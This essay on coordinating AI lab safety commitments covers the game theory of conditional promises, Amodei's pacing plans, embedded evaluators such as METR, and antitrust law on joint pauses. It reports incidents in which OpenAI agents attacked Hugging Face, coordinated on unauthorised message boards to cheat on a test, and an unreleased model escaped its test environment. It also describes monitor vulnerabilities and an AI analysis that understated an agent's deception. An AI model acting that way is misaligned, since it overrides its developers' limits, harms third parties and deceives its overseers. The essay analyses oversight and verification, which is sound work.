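If lab A is 90% sure that B is keeping its safeguards and 90% sure that C is, and treats the two as independent, p is 81% and A keeps its own. If A is only 50% sure about C, p falls to 45% and A drops its safeguards. B has the same doubts about C, so it drops its safeguards too. C may have had excellent safeguards all along but been secretive about them, yet its own promise no longer applies once A and B have dropped theirs. A lab that openly refuses to take part has the same effect more quickly.

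The problem gets worse as the number of labs grows. With three equally trusted labs, each must be at least 71% sure of each rival. That threshold rises to 87% with six labs, the number that signed the White House Accord, and to 94% with twelve.

The condition also has an advantage that depends on how quickly a lab can find out what its rivals are doing. The payoff of 0 is for a careful lab that stays exposed for the whole period. A lab that could discover within days that a rival had no safeguards, and respond, might lose much less. If it earned 0.8 instead of 0, keeping safeguards would be the better choice with just over a one in six chance that both rivals had them. Conditional promises therefore work much better between labs that can inspect one another.

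None of this helps if a lab could earn 5 instead of 2 by dropping its safeguards while its rivals kept theirs. The labs would then be back in the prisoner's dilemma, and a conditional promise alone would not stop them from dropping their safeguards.

Appendix A avoids one of these problems by excluding companies that are far behind. A small lab with poor safeguards cannot release Anthropic from its promise unless that lab is about to build a highly capable model. But a leading lab could do so by publishing nothing, because Anthropic would then lack the "strong evidence" it requires about every such competitor.

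A lab can go first and hope that others follow. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". When recruits join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this happens, but objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence and so encourages its rivals to race too. Going first is also easier when the practice requires little sacrifice. A rival can publish a safety report to attract a few good researchers, but it is unlikely to stop training a model for that reason.

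### Amodei's plan for all the labs

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) proposed that labs slow the rate at which they make models more capable. Amodei's reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

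He was not asking labs to stop training. He wanted them to take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had done so. The plan had three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier lab gives embedded evaluators, outside assessors such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
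3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The steps fit the three-lab problem quite well. Evaluators would give each lab better evidence about the others, common standards would define what each has to match, and global coordination would deal with capable labs outside the group. But Anthropic committed only to letting in evaluators, and the other steps need somebody else's agreement.

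The day before Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman was reported to be discussing a voluntary pause with OpenAI's staff, to be coordinated with rivals if they could agree (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Within nine hours of the essay's publication, the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Altman and Elon Musk were among those who backed the call (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). The newsletter *AI* (Parekh, 2026) also lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as supporters, and reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed. Nvidia sells chips to the labs, which would need fewer of them if they slowed down.

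A conditional commitment states how much a lab would slow down, what the others must do first, and what evidence it would accept. A rival that only says it favours slowing down has specified none of these.

Labs have sometimes slowed down alone, though. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. A lab will evidently accept some delay without a promise from its rivals, at least after a safety incident, but it is much less clear whether it would accept a long delay.

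### The November outline

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei turned to legislation. He proposed five principles for companies at or near the frontier:

- Labs assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside bodies they license, test the models.
- Every frontier lab admits embedded evaluators.
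- A lab waits perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
- The government can block training or release when a model reaches a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security.

These rules would largely solve the three-lab problem because each lab's obligations would no longer depend on what its rivals did. Lab A wouldn't need to guess what B and C were doing, since the same law would apply to all three, at least within one country. Amodei would also let states pass stronger laws and keep companies liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care.

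Anthropic took some steps immediately. It delayed the initial training of its next model from November to January at the earliest. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable.

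Critics thought this was far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes for the sake of argument that once AI is improving itself, it takes six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add only 12 weeks in total.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project. Waiting 60 to 90 days before every improvement would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would postpone it by about two weeks. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues in the meantime. These are medians from a very uncertain model, and Lifland thinks the last figure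 is slightly too low. Still, they suggest that delaying one training run matters less than limiting what a lab does with its finished models.

Lifland and Amodei disagree most about how much time safety research needs. In September Amodei thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks it will take many years, and would pause AI research as soon as possible while trying to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei says American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a delay of a year or two could use up the whole lead unless China slowed down too. He wants tighter export controls partly to make that lead last longer.

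On the same day, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, supported limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want labs to agree on the limits and to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Parekh points out that the proposal includes no waiting period, no role for government and no means of enforcement. Each lab would therefore still have to decide whether to trust the others.

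### What binds anyone now

Very little of this is binding. Amodei's five principles are not yet a bill. The coordination he wants among democracies has set no limit on any lab's pace, and the White House's new hotline with China is for reporting incidents. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, but its rivals' endorsement of the September plan does not oblige them to do the same. Anthropic describes its 14-day wait and other November measures as experiments, so it can end them.

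Appendix A applies to Anthropic until the company changes it. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic promises to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so a rival relying on the old version might get no warning.

California's SB 53 could in principle let a court enforce such promises. But Anthropic says in its RSP that it addresses the law's requirements in separate documents, so the state's attorney general may be unable to enforce Appendix A.

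## How would anyone know that a lab had broken its word?

An outsider can usually find out whether a lab followed a procedure. It is harder to find out whether a safeguard works, and harder still to tell whether the lab has slowed down. Independent evaluators can now work inside Anthropic, which helps with all three, but the company can still stop them from publishing much of what they see.

### Procedures, safeguards and pace

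Suppose a lab promises to test every model before release, to block requests for help with biological weapons, and to wait 14 days before using a new model in its own research. An auditor can use dated records to check whether the lab ran the tests before release, even if the tests were poor.

To check the second promise, the auditor has to try to get past the filters. If she succeeds, they have a flaw, but if she fails, someone more skilled or patient might still get through. METR, the evaluation organisation, reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October 2026 it reported similar results at OpenAI. An auditor who only confirmed that the monitoring was switched on would have missed these vulnerabilities.

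A model may also behave well only because its training taught it to pass the test. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" safety is premature. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could prove false. She still wants outsiders to assess safety, but thinks the public needs to see the evidence as well as the verdict.

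For the third promise, the auditor can prove from a single log that researchers used the new model on the fifth day. To show that nobody did, the auditor has to rule out such use across the whole company, which takes more than one log.

A general promise to slow down is harder to check, because somebody has to measure the pace. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which a lab triples its computing power and makes its methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. An auditor who looked only at computing power would see only the threefold increase. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on far more than computing records, but much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about it.

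### Reports, audits, staff and incidents

Anthropic promises to publish a risk report every three to six months and to disclose each redaction. It must get an outside review if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the redactions would keep readers from judging its conclusions. Anthropic's officers, directors or trustees decide whether the redactions are that serious. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review of any report, but the company may keep that review private.

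METR has reviewed several of these reports and has sometimes disagreed with the company. In May, METR (2026) said that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed in November that the risk from the company's July models had been low, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of that report and much other internal data, so a reader of the public version could not easily have made the same criticism.

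About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it kept its main procedural commitments. The review could catch a late test or a missing approval, but by design it does not assess the results. In this it resembles the Responsible Care audits, which had little effect on chemical pollution.

Staff see more of a lab's work than any visiting auditor. At Anthropic they can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously, and reports about the officer who runs the policy can go to a board member. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted risk reports, so they can object if the public version leaves out something important. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public.

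These channels lead mainly to the people who run the company. If Anthropic confirms a breach that creates a material safety risk, it must tell the board, but it "may" tell the public. Employees often own shares, so they would lose money in a scandal. California's SB 53 legally protects some of them if they take their concerns to the authorities.

Incidents can expose a broken safeguard that no audit found. SB 53 generally gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, but many worrying events do not meet the legal definition. METR documented dozens of cases, across all the major AI companies, in which agents clearly acted against their developers' or users' intentions. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such events systematically and investigate the worst in depth. However, a company with poor monitoring will notice fewer incidents to disclose,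 so it may look safer than a careful rival.

### Evaluators inside the lab

Amodei called embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

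Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that evaluators with this access can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about its release and question employees directly. They might therefore notice if a project the company had promised to delay was continuing under another name, which no published report would reveal. But Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

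Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing its conclusions, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic can redact confidential information, but METR may then disclose the redaction and whether any finding depended on the missing material.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that were stricter on paper, letting Anthropic redact anything or block publication altogether. They had seen only the risk report, and Anthropic redacted nothing. When METR assessed the pace of Anthropic's research with much greater access, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing information that could help other developers move faster.

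That is a legitimate worry, and METR could still share its main conclusions freely. But as evaluators see more, a lab will want to keep more confidential, and the public will have to take more on trust. A rival that distrusts METR's judgement learns little from a conclusion without the evidence, so it may be hardly more likely to detect a breach.

METR does not take money from AI companies. Its funding comes mostly from donations, and it does not accept any from employees of frontier labs. In the six months to August 2026, it raised commitments of about $71 million. However, the companies it assesses give it large amounts of free computing credit, which would be expensive to replace.

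Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic named as an embedded evaluator in September, is in a different position. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, although Anthropic thinks the money should come from a pooled fund or from government. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should not depend financially or operationally on the company it evaluates. Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic, but it has clear reasons to keep the relationship friendly.

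METR has its own conflicts of interest. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) answers no and quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also shares a research centre with some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants.

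The post appeared a month before Anthropic announced the terms, and METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic's reports is evidence against the suggestion that friendship has made it timid. Even so, embedded evaluators can only warn and publish. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether to go ahead. A bank supervisor, by contrast, works for an agency that can order the bank to stop. If METR objected to a training run, it would have to rely on Anthropic's directors, employees or customers to take the objection seriously.

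Other labs have gone less far. Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from agents that companies use internally. Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that OpenAI is expanding its work with outside evaluators. But METR's list of its projects up to early November shows only short visits and individual reviews at OpenAI, and no permanent team at any of Anthropic's rivals. The White House Accord commits its six signatories to using an outside auditor or evaluator, but does not require them to grant the access an employee would have.

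### What outsiders learned at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI control, examine what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the work. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The plan was for two, but OpenAI invited them back twice when the first data had gaps.

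OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and arranged conversations with staff. They took no payment. OpenAI could redact the report, but they said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

*Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that investigators found about 700 agents had joined the attack, where earlier accounts suggested one or two. About 1,200 had been exchanging messages on a board that OpenAI had not authorised. The agents' reasoning showed that most wanted to cheat on a test OpenAI had set them, and only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. Outsiders could hardly have learned this without the transcripts.

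OpenAI had also decided which questions the investigators could ask. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, says nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July, but the investigators could not look into either. They were also not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the breach had spread, or whether the company's own investigation and planned repairs were any good.

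They also could not question the unreleased model behind most of the activity, which OpenAI said it had withdrawn from its own researchers too. Because they had so little time, they relied heavily on another OpenAI model to read the transcripts, and that model had played a small part in the incident. They caught one AI-written analysis that seriously understated how deceptive an agent had been.

The investigation therefore revealed a lot about the agents but very little about whether OpenAI had kept its safety promises. OpenAI published its own account on the same day, but the outsiders had not seen it in advance and did not check its claims. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company also engaged advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. After an air crash in the United States, by contrast, a federal safety board chooses its own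 questions and can demand the records. OpenAI deserves some credit for letting outsiders investigate, since no law required it to, but it could refuse next time.

### What computing records can show

Training a frontier model takes so many chips and so much electricity that a lab would struggle to hide the largest runs. Suppose two labs agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, the level at which a now-revoked US executive order required companies to report. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, would need about 29 days to do that many. If an inspector knows how many chips the centre has and that they were busy for only two weeks, she can rule out a run of that size there.

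An inspector who knows only that a lab's chips were busy for two months can't tell whether the lab trained a forbidden model, served customers or ran thousands of small experiments, since the same chips can do all three. Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, proposed a partial solution in 2023. Chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they were training. The lab would later hand over its account of the training run, and an inspector would repeat a few randomly chosen stretches to see whether the results matched. This could expose a false account of a known run, but it would miss a run on chips the inspector didn't know about.

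A limit on training also misses gains made after training. *Beyond Training* points out that a lab can get more out of a model by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. In one of its examples, a capability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ training calculations needs only 10²⁴. The same data centre could do 10²⁴ calculations in about seven hours.

The study rates twenty ways of monitoring and controlling models in use. Fifteen rely on technology that is in commercial production, but none is adequate against a technically capable state that runs the models itself. One researcher assigned the ratings. A second re-rated seven of them, giving the same rating in five cases and a stricter one in the other two. The low ratings against such states seem justified, since whoever controls the building and the machines has many chances to falsify a record.

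### Why checks across borders are harder

An American lab would need to show a Chinese rival how fast it had been going, and why, to prove that it had slowed down. Anthropic redacted similar information from METR's assessment. A Chinese lab would have the same problem with an American rival.

An evaluator trusted by both companies would hold secrets from each, so it would attract spies. METR had two security incidents in the first half of 2026. METR (2026) believes that the intruders got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. A hostile intelligence service would probably put more effort into breaking in than those intruders did.

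Governments may forbid the exchange even if the companies want it. Anthropic lists export controls and national security restrictions among its reasons for redacting a risk report, and an official who approved a foreign inspector would have to answer for anything that leaked. The inspector's nationality matters too. A lab in Beijing could reasonably doubt that METR is neutral, because the companies METR names as past partners are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and its donors include Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body.

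Inspections can also miss secret sites. Brands under the Bangladesh Accord had to disclose their factories, but an inspector who visited every data centre on a government's list would still not know whether the list was complete.

Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that states could eventually check compliance with rules on large-scale AI through six largely independent layers. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. A state that defeated one layer would still have to get past the others, and a whistleblower might know about a site that appeared in no record. But much of the equipment did not yet exist or had not faced serious attempts to defeat it.

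Until it does, governments will rely largely on their own intelligence services to learn what foreign labs are doing. A government that learns of a breach this way may be unable to prove it without revealing its source, and the accused lab may have to open its records to clear itself.

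## Is an agreement between rival labs lawful?

American law probably lets rival labs share safety research, report incidents to one another and test one another's models. An agreement to pause development is much riskier, because a court may treat it like an agreement between manufacturers to produce less. The terms that would make a pause enforceable would also help a plaintiff prove that the labs had made a deal.

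### What section 1 prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an 1890 antitrust statute, prohibits every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Almost any business contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the section only to unreasonable restraints. Whoever sues must first prove an agreement. A lab that decides alone to delay a model does not break section 1, even if its rivals later make the same decision for their own reasons.

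Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A few kinds of agreement are illegal "per se", meaning the court will not consider the companies' reasons. These include agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output.

A joint pause looks like a limit on output. If three labs agree to release nothing for six months, their customers get fewer new models than they would have under competition. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that courts sometimes use the rule of reason even for such limits. They may do so if they have little experience with that type of agreement, or if the product could not exist without some cooperation. The Supreme Court applied the second reason to college football in 1984, because teams cannot play each other without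 agreeing on rules. Labs can sell models without agreeing to pause, so their better argument is that courts have little experience with safety pauses.

The Justice Department can bring criminal charges under the Sherman Act, while state attorneys general and customers can sue for damages. Suppose a three-month pause reduced the value of 10 million subscriptions by $5 a month each. A court would triple the $150 million loss to $450 million, and the subscribers could collect all of it from any one of the labs. A large lab could afford that, but it would also face years of litigation.

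### A safety defence that failed

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a code of ethics that banned competitive bidding by forbidding engineers to discuss fees until the client had chosen whom to hire. The society argued that clients who chose the cheapest engineer would get dangerous buildings. The Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided that competition benefits the public, and an industry could not escape the law by showing that competition was dangerous in its case. The Court added that exceptions for dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

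An agreement between rival labs to pause AI development might be unlawful even under the rule of reason, because courts mainly count benefits to competition, such as better products or lower prices, and a smaller chance of catastrophe isn't obviously one of them.

Labs could point out that the engineers' ban applied to every job, however simple, whereas a pause might apply only to models that had failed a test. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that a court might also be more lenient because a disaster would mostly hurt people who had never bought the product. That is a good reason to want a pause, but a judge would still have to accept that competition itself is the danger. Joint testing is easier to defend, because customers want models that work safely and testing helps labs supply them.

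### The coordinated pausing scheme

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a detailed plan for a joint pause in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). As Felstead describes it, the plan has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops work on similar models and withholds related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
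4. Developers study the dangerous capability and add safeguards.
5. They resume work only after meeting agreed safety thresholds.

Suppose lab A's new model is found to be good at designing pathogens. A stops work on it, and labs B and C stop work on similar models, which may have passed B's and C's own tests. If B and C carried on, A would fall behind for being honest about its results. But by stopping, B and C withhold products because of a competitor's test, which is the part most likely to trouble a court.

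Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, and Felstead assesses the legal risk of each:

| Version | What the labs promise | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pauses | Nothing; each lab decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Shared auditor | Each lab signs its own contract with the same auditor, and promises to pause if its own model or a rival's fails | Significant, but the labs have an argument for the rule of reason |
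| Pausing agreement | The labs promise one another to commission tests, report failures and pause | High, because a court may find it illegal per se |
| Pauses required by law | Nothing; the labs obey legislation or regulations | None, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

Using a shared auditor may not protect labs from a finding that they conspired with one another. In 2000 a federal appeals court upheld a finding that toy makers had conspired through the retailer Toys "R" Us, which wanted them to restrict sales to discount warehouse clubs. Each maker dealt with the retailer separately but went along on the understanding that its competitors would too. Labs that signed separate contracts with one auditor, each relying on the others to sign, would be in a similar position. Felstead thinks their case would be stronger if the auditor were independent and used objective tests that left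 it no discretion.

OpenAI's charter is harder to classify. The company promises to stop competing with a careful, "value-aligned" project and start assisting it if that project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI could lawfully decide on its own to stop competing. But the other company would presumably have to accept the help, and Felstead thinks the arrangement could count as an agreement to limit output.

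### Terms that also serve as evidence

To make a pause hold, labs would need a clear commitment, a duty to notify one another, a way to verify compliance, and a penalty. Felstead points out that these terms also establish that an agreement exists and what it says. Companies that fix prices usually try to leave no such record. Labs could lower the legal risk by keeping everything informal, but they would find it harder to trust one another.

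A company can face legal action for proposing an agreement that no competitor accepts. In 2004 Valassis, which printed advertising inserts for newspapers, told investors on a public call that it would end a price war if its only competitor cooperated. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged it with inviting the competitor to collude, and Valassis settled in 2006. In June 2026, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic was writing about public policy and did not mention prices, but a careful lawyer would probably still want to review any promise that depends on what competitors do.

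### Refusing to deal with a defector

A private agreement usually relies on its members' power to exclude any member who cheats. When competitors jointly refuse to deal with someone, lawyers call it a group boycott, and some group boycotts are illegal per se.

In the 1930s American dress designers formed a guild to fight cheap copies of their work. Members refused to sell to shops that stocked copies. The guild sent inspectors to the shops, audited its members' books, fined those who broke the rules and ran its own tribunals. The scheme had most of what an effective private rule needs, but the Supreme Court held it unlawful in 1941. The Court said the guild could not organise a boycott to stop copying, even if copying was wrong.

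A safety purpose does not necessarily make an agreement lawful. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a company that made gas heaters alleged that the American Gas Association had denied it a safety seal after tests that its competitors had influenced, and that gas utilities then refused to supply gas for its heaters. The Supreme Court let the claim proceed. If labs and chip suppliers agreed that only labs with an industry certificate could buy advanced chips, an excluded lab could make a similar claim. A supplier such as Nvidia would face less legal risk if it decided on its own not to sell to uncertified labs, though its market power would still make the Sherman Act's separate rules on monopolies a concern.

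The Court was more tolerant in 1985, when an office-supplies shop sued a buying cooperative that had expelled it. The Court said judges should normally apply the rule of reason to an expulsion unless the group has market power or controls something its competitors need. Under that test, the Frontier Model Forum could probably expel a lab with fairly little legal risk, because the lab would lose little. Cutting off the lab's chip supply would do far more harm and carry a much greater legal risk.

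Courts have left some room for sincere safety concerns. In 1983 a federal appeals court said the American Medical Association could defend its boycott of chiropractors by proving a genuine and reasonable concern for scientific patient care that less restrictive measures could not have met. The association failed to prove this and lost. A lab coalition might do better if it had strong evidence that the excluded lab was dangerous, but it would have to present that evidence in court after excluding the lab.

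### Why unions can do what companies cannot

SAG-AFTRA's members jointly refuse to work for producers who have not signed a union contract. Film studios that jointly refused to deal with a producer would risk an antitrust suit, but Congress has passed laws that treat unions differently. The Clayton Act of 1914 declared that human labour is not a commodity, and a 1932 law limited the courts' power to stop strikes. In 1941 the Supreme Court read the two laws together to protect a union that acts in its own interest and does not combine with non-labour groups.

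Forty years later the Court applied this exemption to Actors' Equity, the American stage actors' union, which allowed its members to use only agents it had approved. The Court upheld most of the system but did not let the union charge the agents fees, because the union did not need the fees to protect its members' wages.

Unions lose their protection from antitrust law if they help businesses suppress competition. In New York, an electricians' union made agreements with local manufacturers and contractors that kept out equipment made elsewhere. The Supreme Court ruled in 1945 that the union had violated the Sherman Act by joining with the companies. Labs therefore could not make an agreed pause lawful by getting a union to enforce it.

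The exemption also generally covers employees, not independent businesses. In 1983, Washington lawyers who defended poor people accused of crimes stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. They argued that higher fees would improve their clients' defence. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that their boycott was illegal per se.

Most AI researchers are employees, so a union across several labs could probably jointly refuse work with less antitrust risk than the employers would face. The law protects workers most clearly when the dispute is about pay or working conditions. Protection is less certain if they refuse to build a model because it might endanger the public, and labour law also restricts some boycotts. In 1982, for example, the US Supreme Court held that a longshoremen's union had boycotted illegally by refusing to unload Soviet cargo in protest at the invasion of Afghanistan.

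### The subscribers' suit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for labs to slow down, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all such subscribers nationwide. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, and so reduced the value of the subscriptions (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). As evidence, they cite the public support that Altman, Musk and Hassabis gave Amodei's essay the day it appeared. They also say the coordination began earlier, and point to the July statement by AI company employees.

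The subscribers complain that the companies took a "shortcut" by agreeing among themselves. They do not object to a lab slowing down on its own, or to labs asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. The court seems not to have ruled by early December, less than three months into the case.

On the public evidence, the claim looks weak. Four company leaders said they liked an idea, but they did not announce a common speed, a start date or a penalty. The July statement asked for government help, and the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that competitors may lobby the government together. Courts have also been wary of inferring a deal from public remarks. In 2009 passengers accused Delta and AirTran of using investor calls to agree on baggage fees. The airlines won in 2017, which is somewhat reassuring for the labs, but the case took eight years.

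Later steps in Amodei's plan would make an agreement easier for plaintiffs to prove. If labs agreed on a maximum rate of progress and let evaluators enforce it, plaintiffs would not have to infer the agreement from social media posts.

### Waivers and guidance

Amodei's September essay said that the government should mediate talks between labs, or at least enable them, and would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to start work on giving the public confidence in AI safety. The two positions are compatible if Altman meant testing and common standards, but harder to reconcile if he also meant limits on the pace of development.

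The lawyer Evan Miller, whose view is closer to Altman's, says in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. One existing route is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, which requires courts to judge joint research contracts by the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government of their venture can also limit damages to the actual loss, which in the earlier example would be $150 million instead of $450 million.

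Felstead thinks the 1993 law probably covers joint work such as designing safety tests. It probably does not cover a pause, because it excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or supply of a product. He suggests that Congress amend the law to allow pauses that address a specific risk, have a time limit, and follow a transparent process that others can review.

Congress is unlikely to grant AI companies an antitrust exemption soon. Earlier in 2026, senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). But in September Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under an exemption. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an antitrust exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of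 AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

Critics outside government are suspicious too. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse" and suggests how to structure safety talks until Washington provides real leadership. An exemption could give cover to ordinary collusion. Labs that discussed their release dates for safety reasons would learn when rival products were coming. If they all delayed their next models, each could also earn more from its current ones before replacing them.

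Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed an exemption but thought guidance from regulators would help. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes them anonymously. One warned of a long history of industries "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another cited the engineers' case to argue that regulators should not trade competition for other benefits, but still preferred guidance to an exemption because guidance is easier to withdraw. A third thought that AI developers had already shown they lacked the right incentives, and wanted regulation instead. At least one would have accepted an exemption.

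For testing and information sharing, the experts seem right to prefer guidance. Regulators are now writing new guidelines on collaboration between competitors to replace the government's guidelines from 2000. A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan.

Such a letter does not bind a state attorney general or a subscriber who sues, so it would only partly protect a pause. Informal encouragement from the White House offers even less protection. In 1940 oil companies defended a price-fixing scheme by saying that federal officials had known about it, but the Supreme Court said the companies would have had no immunity even if officials had "winked at" it. The signatories of the White House Accord should therefore not assume that the president's approval would protect them if their regular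 meetings led to an agreement on pace.

### The European test

European law would also apply to a pause that affected customers in the European Union, wherever the labs were based. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and its examples include agreements to limit "technical development". Companies that break it risk fines of up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

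Unlike the Sherman Act, the article contains its own exemption. Companies can defend any restrictive agreement, at least in principle, if they prove four things:

- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
- Every restriction in it is indispensable to achieving that benefit.
- It does not let the companies eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

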